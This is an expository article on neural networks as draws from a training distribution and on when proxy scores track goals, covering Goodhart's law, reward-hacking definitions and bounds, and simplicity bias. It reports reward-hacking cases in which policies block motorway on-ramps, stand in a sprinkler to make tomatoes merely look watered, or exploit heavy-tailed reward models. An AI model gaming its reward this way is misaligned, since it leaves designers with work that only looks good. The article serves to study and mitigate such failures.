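# Trained neural networks as draws from a distribution, and when a proxy can be expected to track a goal

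## How a training recipe defines a distribution over models

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers train one by setting the weights at random and then changing them in many small steps, each of which lowers the error on a batch of example data. Two runs that differ only in their random choices end with different weights, and sometimes with different behaviour. A training recipe (an architecture, a data set, an update rule and a stopping rule) therefore defines a probability distribution over models, and any finished network is a single draw from it.

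Developers can only train on what they can score, such as accuracy on labelled examples or a numerical reward for good answers. That score is the proxy, and the goal is what they care about, usually good behaviour in situations that nobody has scored. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure. People often argue about whether a network with a good proxy score will also serve the goal by asking how proxy and goal vary together across the models that training could have produced. This argument only works if they specify which models those are and how probable each one is.

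### From weights to functions

For a fixed architecture, each complete setting of the weights is a point in parameter space and computes one function, which assigns an output to every possible input. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) named this correspondence the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Many points can compute the same function, but even a small network can have a very large number of possible functions. Their test network had seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output, which gives 128 possible inputs and 2^128 conceivable functions, and they checked that the network could express almost all of them.

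A far smaller network is enough to show how the pieces fit. Take a perceptron, the simplest neural network, with two inputs x1 and x2 that are each 0 or 1, and two weights w1 and w2. It outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. Parameter space is now a plane. The input (0,0) always gives 0. The output on (1,0) depends on the sign of w1, the output on (0,1) on the sign of w2, and the output on (1,1) on the sign of their sum. Doubling both weights changes none of these signs, so each function occupies a wedge of the plane with its tip at the origin. There are six wedges. (AND is missing, since it would need two weights that are not positive to have a positive sum, and XOR is missing for the mirror-image reason.)

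If both weights are drawn independently from the same Gaussian centred on zero, a quarter of the draws have two negative weights and compute the constant 0. Another quarter have two positive weights and compute OR. The line w1 + w2 = 0 cuts each of the other two quarters in half, which leaves four functions with probability 1/8 each. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that for a perceptron of this kind with n inputs, and weights whose distribution is symmetric under sign flips, the number of input combinations mapped to 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. Here that means 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probability 1/4 each. Individual functions are not equally likely, even before training, because only one function maps nothing to 1, while two functions share the probability of mapping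 exactly one input combination to 1.

### From a random start to a finished network

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes training as one update map applied T times to the starting weights θ₀. A list ξ contains the random influences during training: which examples go into which batch, random alterations of the data, and small non-determinism in the hardware. Together, θ₀ and ξ fully determine the final weights θ_T, so all the randomness in the outcome comes from them.

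So the distribution over finished models arises like this:

1. The initialisation distribution spreads a cloud of probability over parameter space.
2. Each update moves every point of the cloud, in a direction that depends on the training data at that point and on the batch.
3. After T updates the cloud has a new shape, which is the distribution over final weights.
4. Adding up the probability of all final points that compute the same function gives the distribution over functions.

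In practice a seed, the number that starts the random number generator, fixes θ₀ and most of ξ. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, adding nine runs to an existing one at each size to give ten draws per recipe. They kept code, data and settings fixed across 143,000 update steps, while the seed changed the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. These two sources of randomness can also be varied separately. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares variants of the 160-million-parameter model that differ only in initial weights with others that differ only in data order.

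Early training does not preserve the shape of the initial cloud, at least at fine scale. Kwok and colleagues copied a network partway through training, nudged one copy, and trained both with identical ξ. Nudging a single weight early in training reliably made the two runs diverge, but the same nudge later did not do so reliably. Their measures of divergence include the distance between the final weights and the rise in loss (the error that training lowers) along the straight line between them. Neither measure determines how differently the two networks behave, because networks with distant weights can compute the same or nearly the same function.

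### Three distributions over functions

The definitions that recur in this literature come from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the small-step training described above. Here the term also covers close variants such as Adam.

The prior P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f. It involves no training data at all.

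The Bayesian posterior P_B(f|S) is the distribution over functions obtained by drawing weights at random, without training them, and keeping only the networks that get every example in a training set S right. Functions that fit S keep the same relative probabilities they had under the prior, so if OR was twice as probable as another fitting function, it still is. For a function f that fits S, P_B(f|S) = P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total prior probability of all fitting functions. For any other function, P_B(f|S) is zero.

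P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD, started from random weights and run on S, ends at f. Mingard and colleagues describe it as a measure of the size of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to f. They stop each run at the first pass through the data with no errors and discard runs that never achieve one. They treat longer training as a separate case.

The perceptron shows how far these can differ. Let S contain one example, the input (1,0) with the correct output 1. The posterior keeps the half-plane where w1 is positive. Gradient descent does something else. Because the second input is 0, the error on this example does not depend on w2, so every step raises w1 and leaves w2 where it started. Points with positive w1 already fit, and a rule that stops at the first fit leaves them alone. Points with negative w1 slide across and, if the steps are small,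 halt just past zero. With a standard loss such as cross-entropy, which keeps falling as w1 grows, a run without a stopping rule pushes w1 up indefinitely until it outweighs any w2. The probabilities follow from the geometry:

| Function | Output on (1,0) | Output on (1,1) | P | P_B | P_SGD, stop at first fit | P_SGD, train on indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
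| OR | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| copy x1 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| x1 and not x2 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| copy x2 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 and not x1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns share the architecture, the initial distribution and the data, and every network in them has a perfect training score. On the input (1,1), which is not in S, the chance of an output of 1 is 3/4 under the posterior, 5/8 under SGD with early stopping, and 1 under SGD without it. This proves that the gap can exist, but a two-weight network with one training example is too extreme a case to show how big the gap would be in a large network.

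Much of the theory assumes that P_SGD is close to P_B. Valle Pérez and colleagues explicitly assumed that SGD samples the region of zero training error nearly uniformly, so that they could apply their bound on errors outside the training set. The volume hypothesis, that training finds functions roughly in proportion to the share of parameter space they occupy, is the same idea treated as an empirical claim.

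"Function" usually has a narrower meaning in this work than the word suggests. Mingard and colleagues identify a function by its labels on the training set plus a chosen test set, since nobody can tabulate a network's outputs on all possible images. Two networks that count as the same function under that definition may still give different outputs on other images, which is a problem if the goal depends on those images. Some older work on SGD as Bayesian inference also uses "distribution" in a different sense. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) studies the distribution of weights visited by a single run at a constant step size, which approaches an optimum and then keeps moving around near it. P_SGD instead describes variation across separate runs from fresh random starts.

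### The correlation argument

Write U(m) for the proxy score of a model m and V(m) for its score on the goal. The argument from correlation then has this form:

1. Every model m that training could produce has a proxy score U(m) and a goal score V(m).
2. Across models drawn from a distribution D, U and V correlate positively. *(This premise names the distribution.)*
3. Training yields a model with a high U, and its V is what one would expect of a draw from D that happened to have the same high U.
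4. So the trained model probably has a higher V than a typical draw from D.

Pessimists can use an argument of the same form. If U and V are unrelated across D, or negatively related at the top of the range, the trained model will probably disappoint. In either version, people tend to state premise 2 without mentioning D ("the proxy correlates with what we want") and then accept premise 3 without examining it.

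In the perceptron, let U be 1 if the network outputs 1 on (1,0), and let V be 1 if it outputs 1 on (1,1). Across randomly drawn weights, each is 1 half the time and both are 1 with probability 3/8, so their correlation is 0.5. Premise 2 holds with D as the prior. By the argument, a network with U = 1 should have V = 1 with probability 3/4. This is correct for the posterior, because a draw from the posterior is by definition a draw from the prior that happened to fit. Premise 3 fails for SGD, and the prediction is too high in one case and too low in the other. Choosing P_SGD as D doesn't help, because every network that finished training has U = 1, and V can't correlate with something that doesn't vary. A useful D must also include models that score badly.

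Researchers studying reward hacking, where a system scores well on its reward but badly on what its designers wanted, have also had to specify a distribution. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) work in reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses actions in a changing environment and collects rewards. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if it correlates with the true reward at r > 0 over the situations and actions that a named base policy encounters. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, the true reward is minus the total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The base policy therefore determines both where the correlation holds and what counts as a bad result.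 *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps this definition but calls the base policy the "reference policy".

Their correlation is taken over situations and actions, but premise 2 needs one taken over models, so the definition does not transfer directly. It is still a good pattern for stating the premise. There is evidence that stating a correlation without its distribution misleads people in practice. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) points out that the policy determines the correlation through the situations it reaches, so the paper measures the correlation twice, at a checkpoint from the first 1% of training and at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. Reward hacking occurred even where proxy and true reward had a significant positive correlation.

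### Garrabrant's question

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, raised a general form of the doubt about premise 3 when he asked how gradient descent interacts with Goodhart's law. He wrote that he often pictures optimising for some U as drawing points at random and keeping the one with the highest U, and that he might call using 2^n points "n bits of optimization". He suspected that this is a poor picture of most real optimisation, but allowed that it might be a good one.

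The bits come from an older proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, which takes the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved and counts the halvings needed to get down to that share. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the second best of eight outcomes is in the top quarter, so reaching it counts as two bits. The share depends on a background measure over outcomes, so the number of bits is also relative to a distribution. It doesn't depend on how the optimiser reached the outcome. Half of the perceptron's prior fits the training example, so all three ways of fitting it count as one bit, even though they give three different results on the goal.

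Garrabrant imagined an AI system that designs rockets for a human to approve or reject. He worried that human approval might be a good proxy for human value when the system samples even very many designs, but a bad one when a local search changes a design step by step to increase approval, since the search could find ways to win approval that have little to do with a working rocket. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, made him more worried. One reply was that local search may just be a much stronger optimiser. Sampling would then stop at a barely approved design while local search would reach a very highly approved one, so the two would differ in the amount of optimisation rather than its kind.

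His proposed experiment addresses that objection by holding the proxy score fixed. The experimenter chooses a true function V and a proxy U, draws two separate groups of points from some distribution μ, and improves each point in the second group by a few steps of local search on U. The experimenter then keeps only the points from either group whose U falls in the same narrow, high band, and compares the two groups' average V. In an early trial, which group had the higher average V depended on how the experimenters had fitted the proxy.

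Garrabrant's points can be any kind of candidate solution, including settings of a network's weights. In that case, μ is the distribution of random initial weights and U is the fit to the training set. Sampled weights that fit the training set perfectly follow P_B, and weights that gradient descent brings to a perfect fit follow P_SGD. His question then splits into two. The first is which distribution over functions training produces, and how far it is from P_B. The second is how much of a correlation between proxy and goal, measured or assumed under one of these distributions, remains under the other.

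## Mathematical results on proxies and goals under different distributions

### Three input bits, 256 functions

Three bits can take eight possible values, so there are 2^8 = 256 functions that take three bits as input and give one bit as output. The designers want one of these functions, called the target. They can check a candidate's answers on six of the eight inputs. The proxy U is the candidate's accuracy on those six inputs, and the goal V is its accuracy on the other two.

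Suppose first that all 256 functions are equally probable. Each output is then an independent coin flip, so the answers on the six checked inputs carry no information about the other two, and the correlation between U and V is 0. Four functions get all six right. One of them is the target, two get one of the remaining inputs right, and one gets both wrong. The expected goal accuracy given a perfect proxy score is therefore 50%, the same as without knowing the proxy score.

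The probabilities can change while the functions, the proxy and the goal stay the same. If half of all draws are the target and the other half are uniform as before, U and V both have mean 3/4, their variances are 1/12 and 1/8, and their covariance is 1/16, so their correlation is about +0.61. On average, 65 of every 128 draws have a perfect proxy score. Of these, 64 are planted copies of the target and one comes from the uniform half, with an expected goal accuracy of 50%. The expected goal accuracy given a perfect proxy score is therefore 64.5/65, or about 99%. If the planted function is instead a decoy that is right on the six checked inputs and wrong on the other two, the correlation is about −0.61 and the expected accuracy is 0.5/65, or about 1%.

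| Distribution over the 256 functions | Correlation of U and V | Expected V when U is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| uniform | 0 | 50% |
| half target, half uniform | +0.61 | 99% |
| half decoy, half uniform | −0.61 | 1% |
| 1% target, 99% uniform | +0.03 | 70% |

The bottom row shows that the size of a correlation can be misleading. Planting the target in 1% of draws leaves the correlation close to zero, but only one in 64 uniform draws gets a perfect proxy score, so planted copies make up about two fifths of all perfect scorers. In the half-target distribution, all of the correlation comes from the perfect scorers. A function that gets five of the six right can only come from the uniform half, so its expected goal accuracy is 50%, the same as for a function that gets none right.

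The uniform row is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for supervised learning in the 1990s. If all target functions are equally probable, every learning algorithm has the same expected accuracy on inputs outside its training set, and with yes/no outputs that accuracy is 50%. The theorem fixes the learner and averages over targets, while the example fixes the target and averages over candidate functions, but the arithmetic is the same because accuracy depends only on where two functions agree. Learning works in practice, so the theorem's uniform average must be a bad description of real problems and real learners. The theorem still shows that we can't infer good accuracy on other inputs from good training accuracy without a premise about which functions are more probable than others.

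### Selection when the error is independent of the goal

Scores usually come on a finer scale than this, and the standard model for them is a joint Gaussian distribution. Write μ for the means, σ for the standard deviations and ρ for the correlation. The expected goal score of a model with proxy score u is then

E[V | U = u] = μ_V + ρ · (σ_V/σ_U) · (u − μ_U).

If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, a model that scores k standard deviations above average on the proxy has an expected goal score ρk standard deviations above average. With ρ = 0.5, a model four standard deviations above average on the proxy should be about two above average on the goal, with only about a 1% chance of a below-average goal score. As long as the correlation is positive, selecting harder on the proxy always raises the expected goal score.

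The shortfall (two standard deviations where the proxy showed four) is called regressional Goodhart. It occurs because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors that happened to be favourable. The term comes from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 list of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The list also includes extremal Goodhart, in which extreme proxy scores occur under conditions unlike those where the correlation was observed. The Gaussian model excludes extremal effects because it uses a single straight line to relate proxy to goal across the whole range.

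To see how much depends on the Gaussian shape, write the proxy as U = V + X, where X is an error independent of the goal, and model optimisation as keeping only draws with U above a threshold t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved two contrasting theorems about what happens to the expected goal score as t grows:

1. If the upper tail of X falls off faster than any exponential, as a Gaussian tail does, and V has no upper limit, then E[V | U > t] grows without limit.
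2. If X is subexponential and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than the tail of X, then E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V], the average with no selection at all.

"Subexponential" is a slightly stronger condition than "heavy-tailed". It means that when the sum of two independent draws of X is very large, it is almost always because one of the draws is huge. "Sufficiently lighter" means that V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a linear factor. That is, for some power p above 1, t^p times the chance that V exceeds t becomes negligible compared with the chance that X exceeds t as t grows.

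A numerical example shows why the tails matter so much. Suppose the goal score V is a standard Gaussian and the proxy score U, which is V plus an error X, must exceed 10. If X is also a standard Gaussian, an error above 10 is about ten billion times less probable than an error and a goal score both above 5. High proxy scores therefore come from models with both a high goal score and a large error. If instead X exceeds x with probability 1/x³, an error above 10 has probability 1/1000. A goal score of 3 would reduce the error needed to 7, which is about three times as probable, but only one draw in 740 has a goal score that high. Nearly every proxy score above 10 is therefore that high because of error alone, and the goal score behind it is an ordinary draw of V.

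*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same additive model and covers cases between these extremes. When the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected goal score rises and then levels off, because raising an already high threshold leaves the mix of goal scores among the survivors unchanged. With errors that average 0.1, the plateau is at 0.90. With a power-law error like 1/x³, the expected goal score rises, peaks, and falls back towards the unselected average, which resembles the curves from experiments on reward-model overoptimisation. During the fall, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the survivors. A model with a low goal score needs a bigger error to pass the threshold, and a power-law error tends to exceed the minimum needed by an amount proportional to that minimum, so the highest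 proxy scores go disproportionately to models with low goal scores. When both goal and error follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail.

The paper's practical estimate is that, for the bounded goal with a power-law error, harm can begin once selection keeps less than about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates. This threshold is just under half at ρ = 0.9 and 14% at ρ = 0.99, and safely keeping only the top 1% requires ρ = 0.99995. For Gaussian errors, by contrast, the correlation within the selected group falls extremely slowly as selection tightens.

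Kwa and colleagues call the complete loss of the gain "catastrophic Goodhart", but that name is stronger than their result. Under independence, the selected models are no worse on average than unselected ones. Whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on how bad unselected models are, and therefore on the distribution they are drawn from.

### Objections to the additive model

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised two objections to an earlier presentation of this model by Thomas and Kwa. First, goal and error are independent relative to some distribution over possible solutions, and the model doesn't specify that distribution. She guessed that it might be interpreted as an inductive bias, such as a preference for simple solutions. Second, she found independence implausible. People choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in an ordinary domain, and they worry about Goodhart's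 law because in other domains the proxy may be unrelated to the goal or opposed to it, which is different from adding random noise to the goal. For example, smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world where lifelike figures far outnumber humans. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is usually informative, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

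The missing distribution matters for the theorems as well as their interpretation, because the weight of a proxy's tail depends on the distribution its inputs are drawn from. For example, Kwa and colleagues tested Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, which is a network that scores text as a stand-in for human judgement. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, its scores looked roughly Gaussian. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), its scores had a heavier tail than a Gaussian, but statistical tests did not settle whether the tail was heavy in the technical sense. Kwa and colleagues considered the chat model the more reasonable starting point and concluded that the rewards are probably light-tailed. However, sampling is a poor way to explore a tail, and even if the reward as a whole is light-tailed, that suggests but does not prove that its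 error is too.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang are more explicit about the distribution. Their candidates can be the weights of a neural network, and they mention networks after 100,000 steps of SGD from a random start as one possible distribution. They list as an open question which distribution over parameters best describes a network after enough optimisation.

Kwa and colleagues agree that real errors probably violate the independence assumption, and they add that the obvious ways of weakening it make their theorem false. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example without independence. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, so an auditor who checked only those two numbers would find nothing wrong. However, the error's tail is slightly heavier where the goal score is worse. As the threshold on the proxy rises, the cases that pass it come from ever worse regions, and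 the expected goal score falls without limit. In the earlier theorems, independence limited the damage to losing the gain in the goal score.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work through two families of distributions in which goal and error depend on each other. In the Gaussian family, let the goal have variance a, the error variance b, and their covariance be c. Above a high threshold m on the proxy, the expected goal score is approximately

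m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They assume a > b, which guarantees that a + c is positive, so the goal still improves without limit and dependence changes only the slope. This fits the general Gaussian formula, because a + c is the covariance between proxy and goal, and a positive correlation in a joint Gaussian cannot become negative. Within the selected group, the correlation shrinks to zero even as goal scores rise. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. A vanishing correlation within a highly selected group is therefore weak evidence that the selection has failed.

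The other family has an exponentially distributed goal score and a heavy-tailed error, coupled so that large errors tend to occur where the goal score is small. Selection on the proxy drives the expected goal score to its minimum of zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. Lighter tails were safer when the error was independent of the goal. These two families are not a general theory of dependent errors, but they show that tail weight alone does not determine whether a proxy tracks its goal.

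A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang comes closer to the failures Kosoy had in mind. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the user has already seen, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings of the algorithm, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8, which is strong by most standards. Yet the setting with the highest proxy score had a goal score of only 986, while the best available was 56,539. The example is artificial and they present it as suggestive only, but its distribution is explicit.

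### Why the set of policies decides whether a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hackability relative to a set of policies, without choosing a distribution. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable relative to that set if it contains two policies, π and π′, where π′ has the higher expected total reward under one reward function and π has the higher under the other. Writing J₁ and J₂ for the expected total rewards under the two functions, this means J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). A tie under either reward does not count as a reversal.

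The paper's introductory example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Changing the value of one room can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that rewards all three equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

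In that example the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Allow policies that choose actions with any probability, and almost every proxy becomes hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small variations of it, then two unhackable rewards must either rank all policies identically or include one that is constant. The reasoning is geometric:

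1. Describe each policy by its visit counts, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less.
2. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of visit counts, and a policy scores higher the further it lies along that direction.
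3. If two rewards point in different directions, there is a way to move that gains on one and loses on the other.
4. An open set has room for a small step in every direction, including that one.

The theorem also applies if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both of these sets contain open sets.

Finite sets of policies are different because there are gaps between their visit counts. One can rotate the true reward's direction until two policies first tie. Since a tie doesn't reverse their order, the rotated reward is unhackable without being equivalent to the original. Skalse and colleagues concluded that such a reward exists for every finite set with at least two different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they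 do, every pair of policies ties at the same moment, so the reward at the first tie gives every policy the same value, and any further rotation reverses the whole ordering. The paper also extends the theory to errors in an agent's model of its environment. In that setting, large policy sets again make reversals essentially unavoidable, and the guarantee for finite sets fails.

A proxy can be safe by this definition if the set of policies is small enough. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected reward is unhackable relative to a set of two policies, the reference policy and the optimal policy for the corrected reward. The result does not cover other policies that training might pass through or stop at.

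The definition applies to the three-bit example if each input is a state, each output is an action, and the 256 functions are the deterministic policies. Proxy and goal are hackable relative to this set. For example, one function gets all six checked inputs right and both others wrong, while another gets five of the six right and both others right. The first scores higher on the proxy, and the second scores higher on the goal. Proxy and goal are hackable in every row of the table, even though the expected goal accuracy after selection ranges from 1% to 99%, because hackability depends on which policies are in the set and not on how probable they are.

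Skalse and colleagues recognise this limit. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Part of the problem is that the definition treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it counts a policy with low proxy reward and enormous true reward as evidence of hackability, although a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. They suggest a probabilistic version, and note that it would seem to need assumptions about how likely an optimiser is to encounter each policy, which means a distribution over policies.

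### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues find unhackability too demanding for realistic proxies. They define r-correlated proxies, which only have to correlate with the true reward under a base policy. This definition again depends on a distribution, the one the base policy produces, so the proxy may be arbitrarily wrong about situations that the base policy never reaches.

Their main theorem bounds how much true reward a new policy can lose. Measure the change in average reward from the base policy to the new one in standard deviations, for proxy and true reward alike. Let χ² (chi-squared) measure how far the new policy's visits have moved from the base policy's: for each pair of a state and an action, divide the new visit frequency by the old one, subtract 1 and square, then average over the base policy's visits. The bound is

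true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for, proxy − r·true, then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the old visits to the new ones can raise its mean by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

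If r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, the penalty is 0.8. A proxy gain of 0.9 then guarantees a true gain of at least about 0.17, while a proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees only that any true loss is at most 0.5. The proxy gain cannot exceed √χ², which is 1 here, so the largest true gain the bound can guarantee is one third. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for every r strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

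The theorem assumes neither independence nor light tails, only finite variances. When tails are heavy, the choice of distance matters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model on the scores of a reward model, and they usually penalise its KL divergence from the original model, another measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model. A policy can shift a probability of c/t onto outcomes with rewards above t, which raises the mean reward by about c. As t grows, the KL divergence caused by the shift goes to zero, so a policy can have an enormous average reward and be almost indistinguishable from the original. The χ² divergence squares the ratio of new to old probabilities, and if the reward has finite variance, the same shift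 makes it grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues also tested whether such a shift was possible in practice. They searched for high-scoring text under Starling, and calculated that a policy producing the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) and gain a few hundredths of a reward point. Their search covered only a small part of the possible texts.

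Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method, ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), which maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². They tested it in five settings. In the traffic simulator, optimising average speed without a penalty leads the controlled cars to block motorway on-ramps, so that cars already on the motorway move freely while the others wait to join. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns, and the proxy for an insulin controller emphasises the cost of insulin over the patient's health. In a gridworld, a robot that should water tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler from which all tomatoes appear watered. The RLHF setting uses a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In all five, proxy and true reward were correlated under the base policy, but optimising the proxy without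 restriction produced a policy with lower true reward than the base policy.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
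| true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

These are median true rewards over five runs (higher is better). Penalizing actions alone improves the pandemic and insulin policies only a little. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but the effects add up and push blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalties on actions and on visits are the same. The figures somewhat overstate how well every penalty works, because they use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding that strength requires the true reward, which developers are assumed not to have.

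*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* raises this criticism and also sharpens the bound. It treats the true reward as an unknown that could be any function with correlation r to the proxy under the reference policy, and trains for the worst of them. With proxy and true reward rescaled as before, the worst case has a closed form:

true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

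The improvement comes from the subtraction under the last square root. Part of the movement measured by χ² is towards situations with higher proxy reward, and on that part the true gain is exactly r times the proxy gain, as in the Gaussian formula. Only movement unrelated to the proxy can do harm. For r = 0.6, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the guarantee rises from 0.17 to 0.19. If all of the movement is along the proxy, it rises from 0.33 to 0.6. If the new policy visits situations that the reference policy never does, there is no guarantee, since nothing limits how bad the true reward could be there.

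In experiments on the same five settings, the resulting "max-min" policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO and stayed competitive on the actual true reward. The worst-case result is less impressive because max-min training optimises exactly that quantity. A more independent test sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic simulators. Max-min policies had higher average reward and lower variance than ORPO across a wide range of levels. ORPO did worse partly because the original implementation undertrained the auxiliary network it uses to estimate χ², so its policies still visited situations outside the reference policy's range. Training that network for longer improved ORPO's worst-case reward. There is not yet a principled way to choose r. The paper searched over several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return,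 which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin.

### Applying the bound to distributions over models

Neither proof depends on anything specific to reinforcement learning. The situations can be models, with a distribution D over models in place of the reference policy's visits and the distribution Q of models that training produces in place of the new policy's visits. The inequalities then bound the average goal score under Q, given the correlation between proxy and goal under D. They apply to any Q, including P_SGD, as long as D gives some probability to every model that Q can produce and χ² between the two can be estimated.

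When Q is D restricted to a fraction p of its models, χ² is 1/p − 1. In the half-target distribution, 65/128 of draws have a perfect proxy score. Restricting to those draws gives a χ² of about 0.97 and raises the average proxy score by 0.87 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.61 between the proxy and the goal, the sharper bound guarantees an average goal accuracy of at least 81%, and the actual average is 99%.

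The guarantee soon becomes useless as selection gets stronger. Twenty bits of selection keep about one model in a million and give √χ² ≈ 1024, while the average of a Gaussian proxy rises by only about five standard deviations. The bound then rules out a loss only if the correlation under D exceeds roughly 0.99999. If the goal and proxy are jointly Gaussian, however, the same selection raises the goal by an expected 2.5 standard deviations at a correlation of only 0.5. The results differ only because the second assumes more about D than the correlation.

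## Mathematical results on which functions networks favour

We can infer little about a distribution over models from a correlation alone, but mathematicians can prove more when the models are neural networks. The simplest case is the prior P(f), the distribution over functions before training.

### A bound from data compression

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A yes/no function of seven yes/no inputs can be written as a list of 128 output bits, one for each possible input. A very short program can print a list of 128 zeros, but most lists have no program much shorter than the list itself.

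Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, showed that when random inputs go into a fixed system, only outputs with short descriptions can come out often. Their bound is a weaker relative of a theorem Leonid Levin proved about random computer programs. For a neural network, the random input is a setting of the weights and the output is the function f. The proof constructs a short description of any probable f:

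1. On a computer, each weight has finitely many possible values. Given the architecture, a short program can go through every setting of the weights, work out which function each one computes, and list all the functions with their probabilities. (This would take absurdly long, but only the length of the program matters.)
2. A standard compression method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, gives every function on the list a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable functions. The codeword for f has about 1 − log₂ P(f) bits.
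3. The listing program and the codeword together identify f. So K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + c, where K(f) is the complexity of f given the architecture and c is a constant that doesn't depend on f.
4. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

Each extra bit of complexity therefore halves the upper bound on a function's probability. Ignoring c, the bound is about one in a million for a function that takes 20 bits to describe, and 2^−128 for one that takes all 128 bits. The average probability over all 2^128 functions is also 2^−128.

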